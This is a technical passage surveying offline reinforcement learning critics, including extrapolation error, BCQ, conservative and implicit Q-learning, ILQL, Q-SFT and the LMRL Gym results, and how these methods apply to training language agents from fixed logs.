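Each of these estimates is unbiased by itself, but choosing the highest one introduces bias. In the last row, the average exceeds 1, the largest possible reward.

Q-learning then passes this overestimate to earlier states. The action that led to this state gets a target of 0.7, although it is worth at most 0.5, and only 0.2 to an agent that then follows the critic. Suppose 30 such states come in a row, each with one logged action that leads to the next state and 100 untried actions worth 0.2. The critic's value for the first state is then the largest of 3,000 estimates, which averages about 0.91. A longer task gives the critic more chances to make a large overestimate, and Q-learning carries the largest one back to the start.

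A Monte Carlo critic avoids this, and so does a TD critic that averages over the logged actions, because neither uses untried actions to compute its target.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the underlying mistake extrapolation error, in which the critic assigns unrealistic values to states and actions that its data do not cover. They point out that these values are not necessarily too high, but that maximization turns the errors into persistent overestimation.

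Their experiments used a simulated one-legged robot and DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as joint forces. Because DDPG cannot list every action to find the maximum, it trains a policy network to output actions that the critic scores highly. In one experiment, two agents learned from the same records, but only one controlled the robot and produced those records. The other agent did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million steps by an expert. It soon began taking actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

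Critics can also overrate untried actions when only a few actions are available. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several methods on fixed logs of Atari games, where the player chooses among a few joystick moves. The existing methods did worse than the policy that produced the logs, and the methods that performed best also had stable value estimates.

### Text has more untried actions, but fresh attempts can correct the errors

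A language agent has far more actions to choose from. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token commands. Two attempts rarely share the same history, so the log usually contains only one of these commands for a given state, and the rest are untried there.

The table above would exaggerate the effect on text, since it assumes independent errors. A network tends to give similar scores to similar commands, so $10^{50}$ commands give it fewer than $10^{50}$ separate chances for an error. But a critic that overrates one useless command may also overrate every variation of it. The practical effect depends on how widely the agent searches. If the agent considers only a few commands that a language model would plausibly write, it will rarely come across the worst errors.

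Training on new attempts can correct the errors that the agent acts on, but a fixed log provides no new attempts. In the example, about seven of the 100 untried actions have estimates above 0.5. When the agent tries the highest-rated one, the outcomes average 0.2, and training on them lowers that action's estimate. The agent then tries the next overrated action. Once it has tried all seven often enough, the logged action is again the highest-rated. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that overestimation may even help an agent that collects its own data, by encouraging it to explore.

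REINFORCE and GRPO avoid the problem because they assign credit only to actions the agent took, based on the rewards that followed. PPO is less prone to it than Q-learning because its critic scores states that the current policy has just reached, takes no maximum over untried actions, and soon receives new outcomes from similar states.

### Choosing only among familiar actions

Developers who have only a fixed log need another remedy. Most of the proposed ones are forms of pessimism: they train the critic to give low values where data are scarce, or avoid consulting it there. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which restricts the maximum to actions that appear in the log $\mathcal{B}$ at that state:

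$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \max_{a' \,:\, (s_{t+1},a') \in \mathcal{B}} Q(s_{t+1},a')$$

In the example, the maximum then covers only the logged action, so the earlier state gets the correct value of 0.5. At the hub, both actions are in the log, so the maximum stays 1 and the critic can still stitch. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the environment is deterministic and the log contains only whole attempts, this rule finds the best policy that uses only logged actions. From any logged state, that policy does at least as well as the policy that produced the log.

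This version needs an exact record of which actions occurred in each state. For large problems, BCQ trains a generator $G$ to imitate the log, samples $n$ candidate actions from it, and takes the one the critic scores highest:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a_i} Q(s,a_i), \qquad a_1,\dots,a_n \sim G(s)$$

The full method also adjusts each candidate slightly to increase its score. It trains two critics and gives more weight to the lower estimate when computing targets, which lowers the value assigned to states where the critics disagree.

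BCQ was the only method in the comparison that matched or beat the policy that produced the data in all the robot tasks. One dataset came from an expert whose actions were replaced with random ones 30% of the time and had noise added otherwise. BCQ did much better than this noisy expert, while imitation did poorly. On clean expert data, imitation was the best method.

BCQ is imitation if it has one candidate and makes no adjustment. Removing the limits on candidates and adjustments turns it into ordinary Q-learning, which is again vulnerable to extrapolation error. Even with ten candidates, errors like those in the example would raise the highest estimate to about 0.51, just above the logged action's. BCQ works because its candidates resemble the logged actions, so their errors should be smaller.

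For a language agent, the generator could be a language model fine-tuned on the log. The model would write several commands, and the critic would choose one. But the agent would rarely take a good action that nobody in the log would have taken.

### Lowering the scores of unseen actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept the critic's full range of actions and changed its training loss instead. In its best-known form, the loss is

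$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{log}}\, Q(s,a)\Bigr] \;+\; \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(Q(s,a) - \text{target}\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The last part is ordinary TD training on the logged actions. The first part is the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing it lowers the scores of all actions, especially those with high scores. The term after the minus sign raises the scores of logged actions.

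In the example, this pushes the scores of the 100 untried actions down and the score of the logged action up. TD training pulls the logged action's score back towards 0.5, but nothing counters the downward push on the others. If the critic stored each action's score separately in a table, the untried scores would keep falling until they contributed almost nothing to the sum. The upward push on the logged action would then fade too, leaving its value at 0.5. In a network, the logged and untried actions separate less cleanly because lowering the score of one action also changes the scores of similar ones.

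Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, a version of this penalty makes the critic underestimate the value of the current policy on average. Individual actions that are common in the log may still score too high. At each state, the amount subtracted is proportional to

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy under evaluation and $\beta$ is the policy that produced the log. If the two are the same, the sum is zero. Suppose instead that the log contains one action 99% of the time and another 1% of the time. A policy that chooses each of them half the time has a sum of about 24. These amounts accumulate over the later states of a task, but $\alpha$ can be smaller when there are more data.

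On many benchmark tasks, conservative Q-learning reached two to five times the final return of earlier methods. It was also the only method that beat imitation on several datasets collected from people. But its penalty treats all rare actions alike, so it can discourage a good action that appears in few of the logged attempts. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method performed worse on mixed logs of random and expert data as the share of random data rose. The formula makes this result expected, since a good policy has to differ more from a log that is mostly random.

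The sum over actions is another difficulty for agents. It is easy to compute when an action is one token, but it can only be estimated from samples when an action is a whole command. Kumar and colleagues found that such estimates can be very noisy when there are many possible actions, and that a variant based on the previous policy's actions can be more stable.

### Using only logged actions

Implicit Q-learning, introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), never asks the critic about an unseen action during training. It learns a separate state value $V(s)$ from the scores of logged actions. Write $u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ for the amount by which a logged action's score exceeds the current state value. Training minimizes

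$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{log}}\Bigl[\,\bigl|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\bigr|\; u^2\Bigr]$$

The weight on the squared error is $\tau$ when the action scores above $V(s)$ and $1-\tau$ when it scores below. At $\tau = 0.5$, the errors count equally and $V(s)$ is the average score of the logged actions. A larger $\tau$ moves $V(s)$, which statisticians call an expectile, towards the score of the best logged action.

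At the hub, the two logged actions score 0 and 1, and the expectile works out to exactly $\tau$. A setting of 0.7 therefore gives the hub a value of 0.7, between the 0.5 of averaged TD and the 1 of the maximum. In the example with 100 untried actions, the state's value is 0.5 at any setting, because only one action is in the log. The critic then learns from the target

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + V(s_{t+1})$$

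which passes value back from state to state without consulting any untried action. Finally, the method trains a policy to imitate the log, giving more weight to actions that scored well:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{log}}\Bigl[e^{\eta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\Bigr]$$

With $\eta = 3$, the good action at the hub gets about 20 times the weight of the bad one, so the new policy would take the good action 95% of the time, up from 50% in the log. ILQL, the method used for Wordle above, applies the same idea to text.

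A value of $\tau$ near 1 comes closest to the best logged action, but it also gives the most weight to scores that are high by chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a balance between these effects. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high $\tau$ reduced total return by 16.2%.

Luck could be a bigger problem for text, because a critic can average it out only over histories that repeat or that its network treats as similar. Implicit Q-learning also limits the agent to roughly what the log contains. The method can combine good actions from different attempts, but it cannot identify a better action that was never tried.

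### A good critic still has to produce a good policy

These remedies all aim to improve the critic's estimates. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that turning the critic's scores into a policy and getting that policy to act well in new states often limit performance more than the critic's estimates do. They varied the amount of data for the critic and the policy separately, across eight simulated control environments and 15,488 training runs.

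One study compared three ways to get a policy from the same critic. Weighted imitation is the last step of implicit Q-learning. Sampling and ranking draws candidate actions from a model that imitates the logged data and takes the one the critic scores highest, much as BCQ does. DDPG+BC follows the critic's gradient to find higher-scoring actions, with a penalty for departing from the logged data. It did at least as well as weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. In one walking task, with critics trained by implicit Q-learning, weighted imitation scored 99, sampling and ranking 140, and DDPG+BC 191.

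Park and colleagues give several reasons why weighted imitation is weak. It can't move beyond the range of logged actions. A few examples with very large weights can dominate training, so the policy overfits to them. And since every weight is positive, training makes even bad actions more likely, so a large network that sees each state only once may imitate the whole log. That last risk seems particularly relevant to language agents, whose histories rarely repeat.

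The main exception was a large maze with long routes, poor data and a sparse reward. There, how the critic learned mattered more than how the policy used it. All three methods scored 0 with averaged TD and between 12 and 24 with implicit Q-learning. Of the eight environments, this one most resembles a long agent task with a reward at the end, so the overall result doesn't show that the critic is a minor concern for agents.

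Park and colleagues studied how policies act in new states. They trained policies from logs on six tasks, let them continue learning from fresh attempts, and compared their actions with an expert's throughout. In many tasks, the policies became more accurate only in the states they visited themselves, and their accuracy on logged states often did not change. This suggests that they had already learned about as much as they could in familiar states, and that their failures came from unfamiliar ones. More varied data generally helped, even when the added actions were worse.

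Pessimism about unseen actions does little to help an agent that is already in an unfamiliar state. Language agents constantly reach such states, although a pretrained model may handle new text better than a robot controller handles new positions. Following the critic's gradient is harder for language agents because an ordinary language model's actions are discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. The remaining options are weighted imitation or sampling and ranking actions.

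### Following a critic's gradient in a language model

A different kind of language model makes gradient-following possible. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, trained a model that starts from random noise and gradually refines a list of numbers for all positions in its answer at once, converting them into tokens only at the last step. The experiments used a small model with 105 million parameters on four kinds of puzzle, including Game24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

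The critic looks at a half-finished answer $s_k$ and predicts whether the final answer will pass an exact checker. It learns from real outcomes, without bootstrapping. To update the policy, the method computes how a change in the model's weights $\theta$ would change the half-finished answer, and how that would change the critic's score:

$$\nabla_\theta V(s_k) = \frac{\partial V}{\partial s_k}\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial \theta}$$

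Following the critic's gradient is a stronger form of optimization than scoring sampled text. When a critic scores samples, training can reinforce an overrated answer only if the policy writes it. The gradient instead shows how to change about 29,000 numbers in a Game24 answer to raise its score, even if the policy has never produced anything like the result.

Han and colleagues kept the critic fixed while training the policy against it. The policy improved at first. Then the critic's average score on the training batch rose from about 3 logits, which corresponds to a 95% chance of success, to over 80 logits, which is practical certainty, while the true success rate on that batch fell from 78% to 0%. Accuracy on new puzzles rose from 44.0% to a peak of 49.3%, then fell to 0.5%. Because the checker was exact, the collapse came from the critic's errors and not from a wrong reward.

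When the critic chose among several sampled answers to the same puzzle, it picked a correct one 94% of the time, compared with 55% for a random choice. Training the critic more before freezing it did not prevent the collapse. A critic can therefore be reliable on answers that the policy normally produces and still be useless once the policy is trained to raise the score the critic gives it.

Retraining part of the critic after every policy step prevented the overrating. The updated policy attempted 32 new puzzles, and the critic's final layers then trained on recent outcomes, including these. The critic's scores stayed calibrated, and the policy's accuracy on new puzzles peaked at 58.2% and ended at 57.5%. A critic-free policy gradient raised accuracy from 44.0% to only 47.4%, but used less computation. Following a critic's gradient can therefore be very effective, as long as the critic is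 retrained as the policy changes.

But fresh outcomes alone were not enough. When the critic started from a language model that had not been tuned to predict success, accuracy peaked at 51.7% and then fell to 13.4%, despite the same retraining. The form of the update also mattered. In a separate test, a single large step using the usual normalized update raised accuracy by 4.4 points, while a raw gradient step of the same length reduced it from 43% to zero.

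An ordinary language agent would probably exploit a frozen critic more slowly, since it can learn only from text it has sampled. But many rounds of reinforcing high-scoring samples can still move the policy away from the data its critic was trained on. PPO limits the resulting errors by retraining the critic on each new batch of attempts. Methods that skip outcomes to save computation, such as Wen and colleagues' method, weaken this protection.

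## Do critics trained on fixed logs make better language agents?

A company may have thousands of recorded customer conversations but be unwilling to let a half-trained agent practise on its customers. A critic trained on the records could learn which replies tend to lead to good outcomes. The language model then needs a way to use the critic's scores when it writes. Researchers published the methods discussed here between 2022 and 2024 and tested them mostly on versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

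### Ranking whole replies

The most direct method is to have the language model write several replies and use the critic to choose among them. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent this way to sell goods listed on Craigslist. The reward is ten times the ratio of sale price to list price, with a penalty of 20 if the negotiation ends in a rejection.

In CHAI, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on negotiations between people writes five candidate replies, with placeholders for any prices. CHAI separately draws five candidate prices, and the critic scores all 25 combinations. Always taking the highest score made the replies too uniform, so CHAI picks a combination at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely.

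The critic learned from the log by Q-learning. For each target, it took the maximum Q-value over five replies that the language model had written in advance, so it didn't have to search through arbitrary text. This resembles BCQ. Adding the penalty from conservative Q-learning changed the results only slightly.

Against five automated buyers, the version of CHAI with the penalty closed 88.7% of its deals and earned on average 0.67 of the list price, counting failed deals as zero. The same GPT-2 without a critic closed 32.9% and earned 0.21. In one conversation, GPT-2 without the critic offered a home for $2,200 after the buyer had proposed $3,000. An older agent with hand-designed negotiation moves closed 80.4% of its deals and earned about as much as CHAI (0.66). Adding the critic therefore improved greatly on imitation alone, but the resulting agent did not clearly earn more than one built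 for the task.

### Adjusting the probability of each token

Ranking can only help if at least one candidate is good. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) instead applies the critic to every token. Its method, ILQL, adapts implicit Q-learning to text by treating each token as an action. One copy of GPT-2 learns to imitate the log. A second copy gets new output layers, called heads, which learn as in implicit Q-learning. The Q head scores every token in the vocabulary, and the V head gives a single value to the text so far.

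When the agent writes, ILQL combines the two models:

$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \beta(a \mid h)\, e^{\eta\,(Q(h,a) - V(h))}$$

Here $h$ is the text so far, $\beta$ is the imitating model, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the critic's scores change its probabilities. Suppose the imitating model gives one token a probability of 70% and another 30%, and the critic scores them 0.2 and 0.5. With $\eta = 8$, the second token's probability rises to 83%. $V$ has no effect on this result, because it is the same for every token and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. $V$ provides the targets for $Q$ during training.

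The formula can lead the agent to choose actions that the critic overrates, because an imitating model gives almost every token some small probability. If a nonsense token has a probability of one in 10,000 and the critic mistakenly scores it 1, then with $\eta = 16$ the agent would write it about half the time. Snell and colleagues added the penalty from conservative Q-learning to lower these mistaken scores, which takes little compute when each action is a single token.

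They tested ILQL on a game in which the agent asks questions about a hidden image. The agent loses a point for each turn until a program can identify the image from the conversation. Two other versions add penalties for questions that produce uninformative answers. One subtracts two points for each "yes" or "no", and a stricter one also penalizes answers such as "I can't tell". Snell and colleagues report these average scores:

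| Training method | Standard reward | Yes/no penalty | Stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all dialogues | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Imitation of the best dialogues | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Critic that averages over logged actions | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

Under the standard reward, critics improved little on imitation because the people in the log already played well. They help more when the reward changes and the logged play is no longer a good example to imitate. Most of the improvement over imitation comes from using any critic, even one that averages over the logged actions (ILQL with the expectile set to 0.5). Favouring the better logged actions adds another 0.34 points in one version and 1.06 in the other.

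Snell and colleagues also built a Wordle log on which an averaging critic should fail. A strong policy and a deliberately bad one make the same first two guesses, and a third policy plays moderately well throughout. On average, the shared opening leads to worse results than the moderate policy's opening. The averaging critic rated the moderate policy's opening higher, while ILQL gave the higher rating to the shared opening, which could lead to the best play.

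Other ways to produce text from a critic did no better than adjusting tokens. With the yes/no penalty, training a new policy by weighted imitation, the usual last step of implicit Q-learning, scored −5.96, compared with −5.57 for adjusting tokens, and the results varied much more across settings. This agrees with what Park and colleagues found in simulated robots. Ranking whole replies with CHAI matched ILQL's score but took 12.1 seconds per dialogue instead of 5.1, and was more sensitive to its settings. The advantages of adjusting tokens are therefore mainly speed and easier tuning.

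Adjusting tokens can also push the agent a long way towards whatever the reward measures. On a log of Reddit comments, ILQL trained against toxicity scored a perfect 0, while imitating only non-toxic comments scored −0.74 and plain imitation of the log scored −3.51. ILQL trained to win upvotes scored −5.00 on the same scale, the value for a moderately toxic comment.

### Storing values in the token probabilities

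A pretrained language model already gives a probability to every token, but ILQL's heads start from random weights. In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) suspected that this wastes much of what the model learned in pretraining, and that a large network has trouble with ILQL's loss, a squared error against targets that keep changing as the critic learns. Their method instead stores the critic's values in the token probabilities.

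Ordinary imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, maximizes $\log p(a \mid s)$ for each logged token. Now give each logged token a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and assign the rest to a dummy token $d$ that never occurs in the log:

$$w(s,a)\,\log p(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - w(s,a)\bigr)\,\log p(d \mid s)$$

On average over the log, this objective is highest when $p(a \mid s) = w(s,a)\,\beta(a \mid s)$, where $\beta$ again gives the frequencies in the log. Dividing the learned probability by $\beta$ therefore recovers the weight, so the weight can serve as a Q-value. Q-SFT sets it to the usual Q-learning target:

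$$w(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \max_{a'} \frac{p(a' \mid s_{t+1})}{\beta(a' \mid s_{t+1})}$$

At the hub, the bad and good actions each make up half of the log and have rewards of 0 and 1. Their learned probabilities become 0 and 0.5, and the dummy token gets the other 0.5. The move from the start to the hub then gets a weight of $0.5 / 0.5 = 1$, the same value that Q-learning gives. The method can therefore stitch, although each training step looks like weighted imitation. In practice, Q-SFT spreads the leftover weight over the other tokens in the vocabulary, so it needs no dummy token.

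Hong and colleagues prove that, if total rewards never exceed 1, the learned probability of any action with a non-negligible value lies between $\beta(a \mid s)\,Q^*(s,a)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$, where $Q^*$ is the value under the best policy. It is therefore a pessimistic estimate, and the pessimism can be severe for rare actions. When the agent writes, it uses

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta\, p(a \mid s)}$$

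without dividing $p$ by $\beta$. A token worth 1 that makes up 1% of the log may get a $p$ of about 0.01, while a token worth 0.4 that makes up 90% gets about 0.36. The policy would then favour the mediocre token, even though the training targets rank the two correctly.

Hong and colleagues compared Q-SFT with imitation and with earlier critic-based methods. In Twenty Questions, where the player loses a point for each question that isn't the correct guess, a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters scored −13.1 with Q-SFT, −14.2 with ILQL and −17.3 with imitation. On the shopping site WebShop, Q-SFT scored 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.55 for imitation and 0.57 for an offline version of ArCHer, another critic-based method. In Wordle, where the Q-SFT and ILQL models both started from random weights, ILQL scored slightly higher, with −2.08 to Q-SFT's −2.11.

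The results on ALFWorld's household tasks are harder to interpret. The agents used LLaVA-1.6, a model that reads images as well as text. Averaged over six types of task, Q-SFT succeeded 22% of the time, imitation 14% and ILQL about 10%. But a prompted GPT-3.5 generated the log they learned from, and it succeeded 34% of the time. Q-SFT was the best of the three but still did worse than GPT-3.5, unless the mix of task types differed greatly between the log and the evaluation.

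To test the idea about pretraining, Hong and colleagues trained GPT-2 models up to five times larger on a tenth of the Twenty Questions log. Q-SFT did much better than ILQL with the larger models. This fits their hypothesis, but Q-SFT changes both the starting weights and the loss, and either could have caused the difference.

### Eight tasks for comparing the methods

Each method so far was tested in its own experiments. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) introduced a shared benchmark of eight language tasks, each with a fixed log and a simulator. Its experiments used GPT-2 small for the five text games, GPT-2 medium for two guessing games, and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) for a task where the agent sells cars.

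The maze is the clearest test of stitching. Its log of about 1,240 attempts covers three sections, but each attempt stays within one, so only those that began in the goal's section reached the goal. In Text-Nav, the agent has to carry stale food from the living room to the kitchen fridge. The Text-Nav log came from two policies, each of which acted well in one half of the house and at random in the other.

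Abdulhai and colleagues count Wordle, chess and chess endgames as stitching tasks too, because their logs mix good and bad moves. These tasks test stitching less strictly, since between 59% and 70% of the logged games were successful. The benchmark tests credit assignment in the maze, Text-Nav and both chess tasks, where success can come from luck, such as starting near the goal or facing an opponent who blunders. The car-selling task also requires the agent to work out which sales strategy led to a deal.

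The Monte Carlo critic in the comparison predicts the reward that each logged attempt went on to earn, and then adjusts the imitating model's token probabilities much as ILQL does. PPO is the only method in the table that collected new attempts. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the lowest possible score, 50 the log's average and 100 the highest:

| Task | Imitation | Imitation of the best attempts | Monte Carlo critic | ILQL | PPO |
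|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Maze, position hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 |
| Text-Nav | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| Text-Nav, location hidden | 49.7 | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
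| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

Some of these figures don't follow from the benchmark's own formula. Imitation's raw score in Guess My City converts to about 59, not 30, which puts it above the log's average rather than below. The raw scores still put the five methods in the same order, so the order is more reliable than the size of the gaps. The chess scores measure little about strategy because they mostly reflect how often an agent attempted illegal moves, which was between 22% and 35% of the time.

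The Monte Carlo critic beat imitation of the best attempts in all ten rows, and ILQL did so in nine. Abdulhai and colleagues filtered the log by outcome to select those attempts, which discarded every failed attempt along with any good moves in it. Imitating only the best attempts also did worse than plain imitation in the endgames.

### A Monte Carlo critic often does as well

ILQL did best where the log was built to require stitching. In the maze, every logged attempt outside the goal's section failed, so a Monte Carlo critic has little basis there for preferring moves towards the goal to moves away from it. ILQL can pass value from one section to the next, and it scored 99.9 compared with the Monte Carlo critic's 75.0. Its expectile setting was 0.99 in the maze, close to a true maximum, and 0.7 in every other task.

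When Abdulhai and colleagues hid the agent's position, ILQL's score in the maze fell to 76.3. The agent then has to work out where it is from its history, the difficulty that Hong, Dragan and Levine described in their work on observation histories.

The Monte Carlo critic beat ILQL in four of the ten rows: Twenty Questions, Guess My City, Car Dealer and the chess endgames. It won 69.3% of the endgames, while ILQL won 56.7%. In Wordle, it was only about three points behind ILQL. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that TD learning may be harder to scale to complex language. That could explain the results in the three dialogue tasks but not in the endgames, where each observation is just a chess position.

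Another possible explanation is that the attempts in these logs rarely share states. In the endgame log, 93% of the positions are distinct, whereas attempts in a small maze constantly pass through the same squares. With few shared states, bootstrapping would have few chances to stitch attempts together but could still spread errors, a problem that a Monte Carlo critic avoids.

Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* that when states form a tree whose branches never rejoin, stitching is impossible and Q-learning should do no better than Decision Transformer. They suspect that writing a reply is such a case, since each token only extends the text. As with other histories, a network that treats similar texts alike could still connect the branches.

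They trained models to write customer-service replies close in meaning to what a person had written. Decision Transformer and imitating only the best replies both improved the average reward by 1.5% to 5% over ordinary imitation. They found ILQL more effective at ranking another model's replies than at writing its own, whereas Snell and colleagues preferred to adjust individual tokens.

The Monte Carlo result also matters for interpreting the results for Q-SFT, whose experiments did not include a Monte Carlo critic. In the LMRL-Gym experiments, that simpler critic scored −13.9 on Twenty Questions with a GPT-2 of the same size, ahead of ILQL's −14.2 and not far behind Q-SFT's −13.1.

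### Writing new branches into a log

Researchers can add good replies or shared states to a log that has too few. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, starting with 1,017 conversations between people in which one person tries to persuade another to donate up to $2 to the charity Save the Children.

A language model reads a whole conversation, including how the other person reacted, and suggests a better reply at an earlier point. The idea is that a model can recognize a mistake afterwards more easily than it can find a good strategy in advance. A second model, fine-tuned on the log, then writes the rest of the conversation from that point. For some of these branches, the researchers used a version trained only on the least successful quarter of the conversations, so that the simulated person would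 not be too agreeable. A language model then estimates the final donation. The branches increased the log to five times its original size, and the researchers used ILQL to train an agent on it.

Each new branch starts from the same words as the original conversation, so both pass through the same state even if the state is the full history. A critic can compare the two continuations from that state and pass the value of the better one back to earlier turns. Combining improvements from different branches is harder. If one branch improves the third reply and another improves the sixth, no conversation in the log contains both, and the new third reply changes the history at the sixth turn. The critic would have to generalize to that changed history to still rate the better sixth reply highly.

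The experiments varied the data and the training method separately, all with a LLaMA model of 7 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues report average donations from simulated users, played by GPT-3.5, and from 15 human participants:

| Training data and method | Simulated users | Human users |
|---|---|---|
| Original log, imitation of the best quarter | $0.42 | $0.31 |
| Log with new branches, imitation of the best quarter | $0.51 | $0.35 |
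| Conversations written from scratch, ILQL | $0.64 | $0.52 |
| Log with new branches, ILQL | $0.85 | $0.57 |

The second and fourth rows compare imitation with a critic on the same enlarged log, and the critic raised simulated donations from $0.51 to $0.85. The third and fourth rows use the same algorithm on different data, and adding the branches raised donations by $0.21. The critic and the branches therefore both seem to matter, at least in simulation. The human results point the same way but are much less certain. Individual donations to the best agent had a standard deviation of $0.75, so a difference of $0.05 between two agents could easily be chance.

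This is good evidence that a critic can use a log better than imitation does, but the improvement need not come from joining branches. ILQL also learns which replies to avoid, because it trains on the failures that imitation of the best quarter discards. In Hong and colleagues' examples, the agent that imitated the best of the enlarged log kept making emotional appeals to a skeptical person, while the ILQL agent trained on that log addressed the person's doubts. The ILQL agent trained on conversations written from scratch also relied on emotional appeals, so the critic alone doesn't explain the difference. An averaging or Monte Carlo critic trained on the new branches might have done about as well as ILQL.

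### A fixed log compared with fresh attempts

Only the LMRL-Gym experiments here compare offline critics with a policy gradient across many tasks. PPO started from the imitating model and collected fewer than 100,000 samples in the simulator. It scored higher than ILQL in four of the ten rows and lower in six. Its largest lead was in the chess endgames, where it won 88.4% of games.

PPO's training was also unstable. In several runs, mostly in the maze, the policy improved and then collapsed. Abdulhai and colleagues adjusted the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and in Wordle they added an imitation loss, but they could not identify the cause. In the maze with hidden position, PPO's final score was below the log's average. A low PPO score may therefore reflect a failed training run rather than a limit on what policy gradients can learn.

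ILQL and PPO also trained on different amounts and kinds of data. In Wordle, ILQL had a million logged games, more than ten times PPO's maximum. In the maze, ILQL had about 1,240 attempts, probably fewer than PPO collected, and still did better. But the maze log was designed to contain every piece of the solution, whereas PPO had to find the pieces by exploring.

Abdulhai and colleagues looked more closely at the endgames, to see whether PPO succeeded only because it had better games to learn from. They trained a model to imitate the games that PPO had played:

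| Method | Endgames won |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the original log | 26.2% |
| Imitation of all PPO's training games | 38.6% |
| Imitation of PPO's last ten rounds | 41.3% |
| Offline version of PPO | 28.4% |
| Monte Carlo critic on the original log | 69.3% |
| PPO with fresh games | 88.4% |

Imitation improved when trained on the new games but still fell far short of PPO. PPO's update wasn't enough without fresh games either, since offline PPO did little better than imitation of the original log. A Monte Carlo critic or ILQL still needs to be trained on PPO's games to show how much of PPO's remaining lead over the offline critics comes from the data.

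PPO also used a bootstrapping critic in these experiments, with lambda set to 0.95. If that setting applies to each token, the observed outcome gets only about 0.6% of the weight when PPO assigns credit to a token 100 places from the end. The benchmark therefore compares two ways of using a critic, and does not include REINFORCE or GRPO. The other baseline that collected fresh attempts used no critic and imitated only the most successful attempts. PPO beat this baseline in eight of the ten rows, but the baseline discards the failures that GRPO would learn from.

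All these results come from models that are small or old by 2026 standards. In 2023, GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt already beat every trained model on Twenty Questions and Guess My City, although it scored 0 on both chess tasks. A stronger pretrained model might recognize equivalent histories more easily, which would help a critic connect attempts, or it might make the imitating model good enough that a critic adds less. The more recent agent training discussed earlier, including GiGPO, CRBC and the terminal agents of Wei and colleagues, relies on fresh attempts, so it doesn't show which effect is larger for an agent that has only a log.

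## Does a critic let an agent learn more from each attempt?

An agent that can still make new attempts can store them in a replay buffer and train on old and new ones together. This is most useful when attempts are slow to collect. On an Android emulator, for example, a single step can take four to five seconds.

### Why old attempts go out of date

PPO and GRPO discard each batch of attempts after a few updates, because the outcomes show how well the actions worked for the policy that took them. A developer could correct for the difference by giving each old attempt a weight, equal to how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it:

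$$\prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

But this weight is a product over all the steps. A 30-turn attempt would get a weight of about 237 if every action had become 20% more likely, and about 0.001 if every action had become 20% less likely. A few attempts would then dominate the update.

A TD critic doesn't need this product. Suppose that, since the failed attempt in the hub example, the agent has learned to take the good action at the hub 90% of the time. A Monte Carlo critic trained on that attempt would move the value of going to the hub towards 0. A TD critic uses only the fact that this move leads to the hub, and takes its current value for the hub as the target. If that value has kept up with the policy, the target is 0.9, and the critic credits the first step correctly even though the attempt failed.

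### ArCHer's turn-level critic

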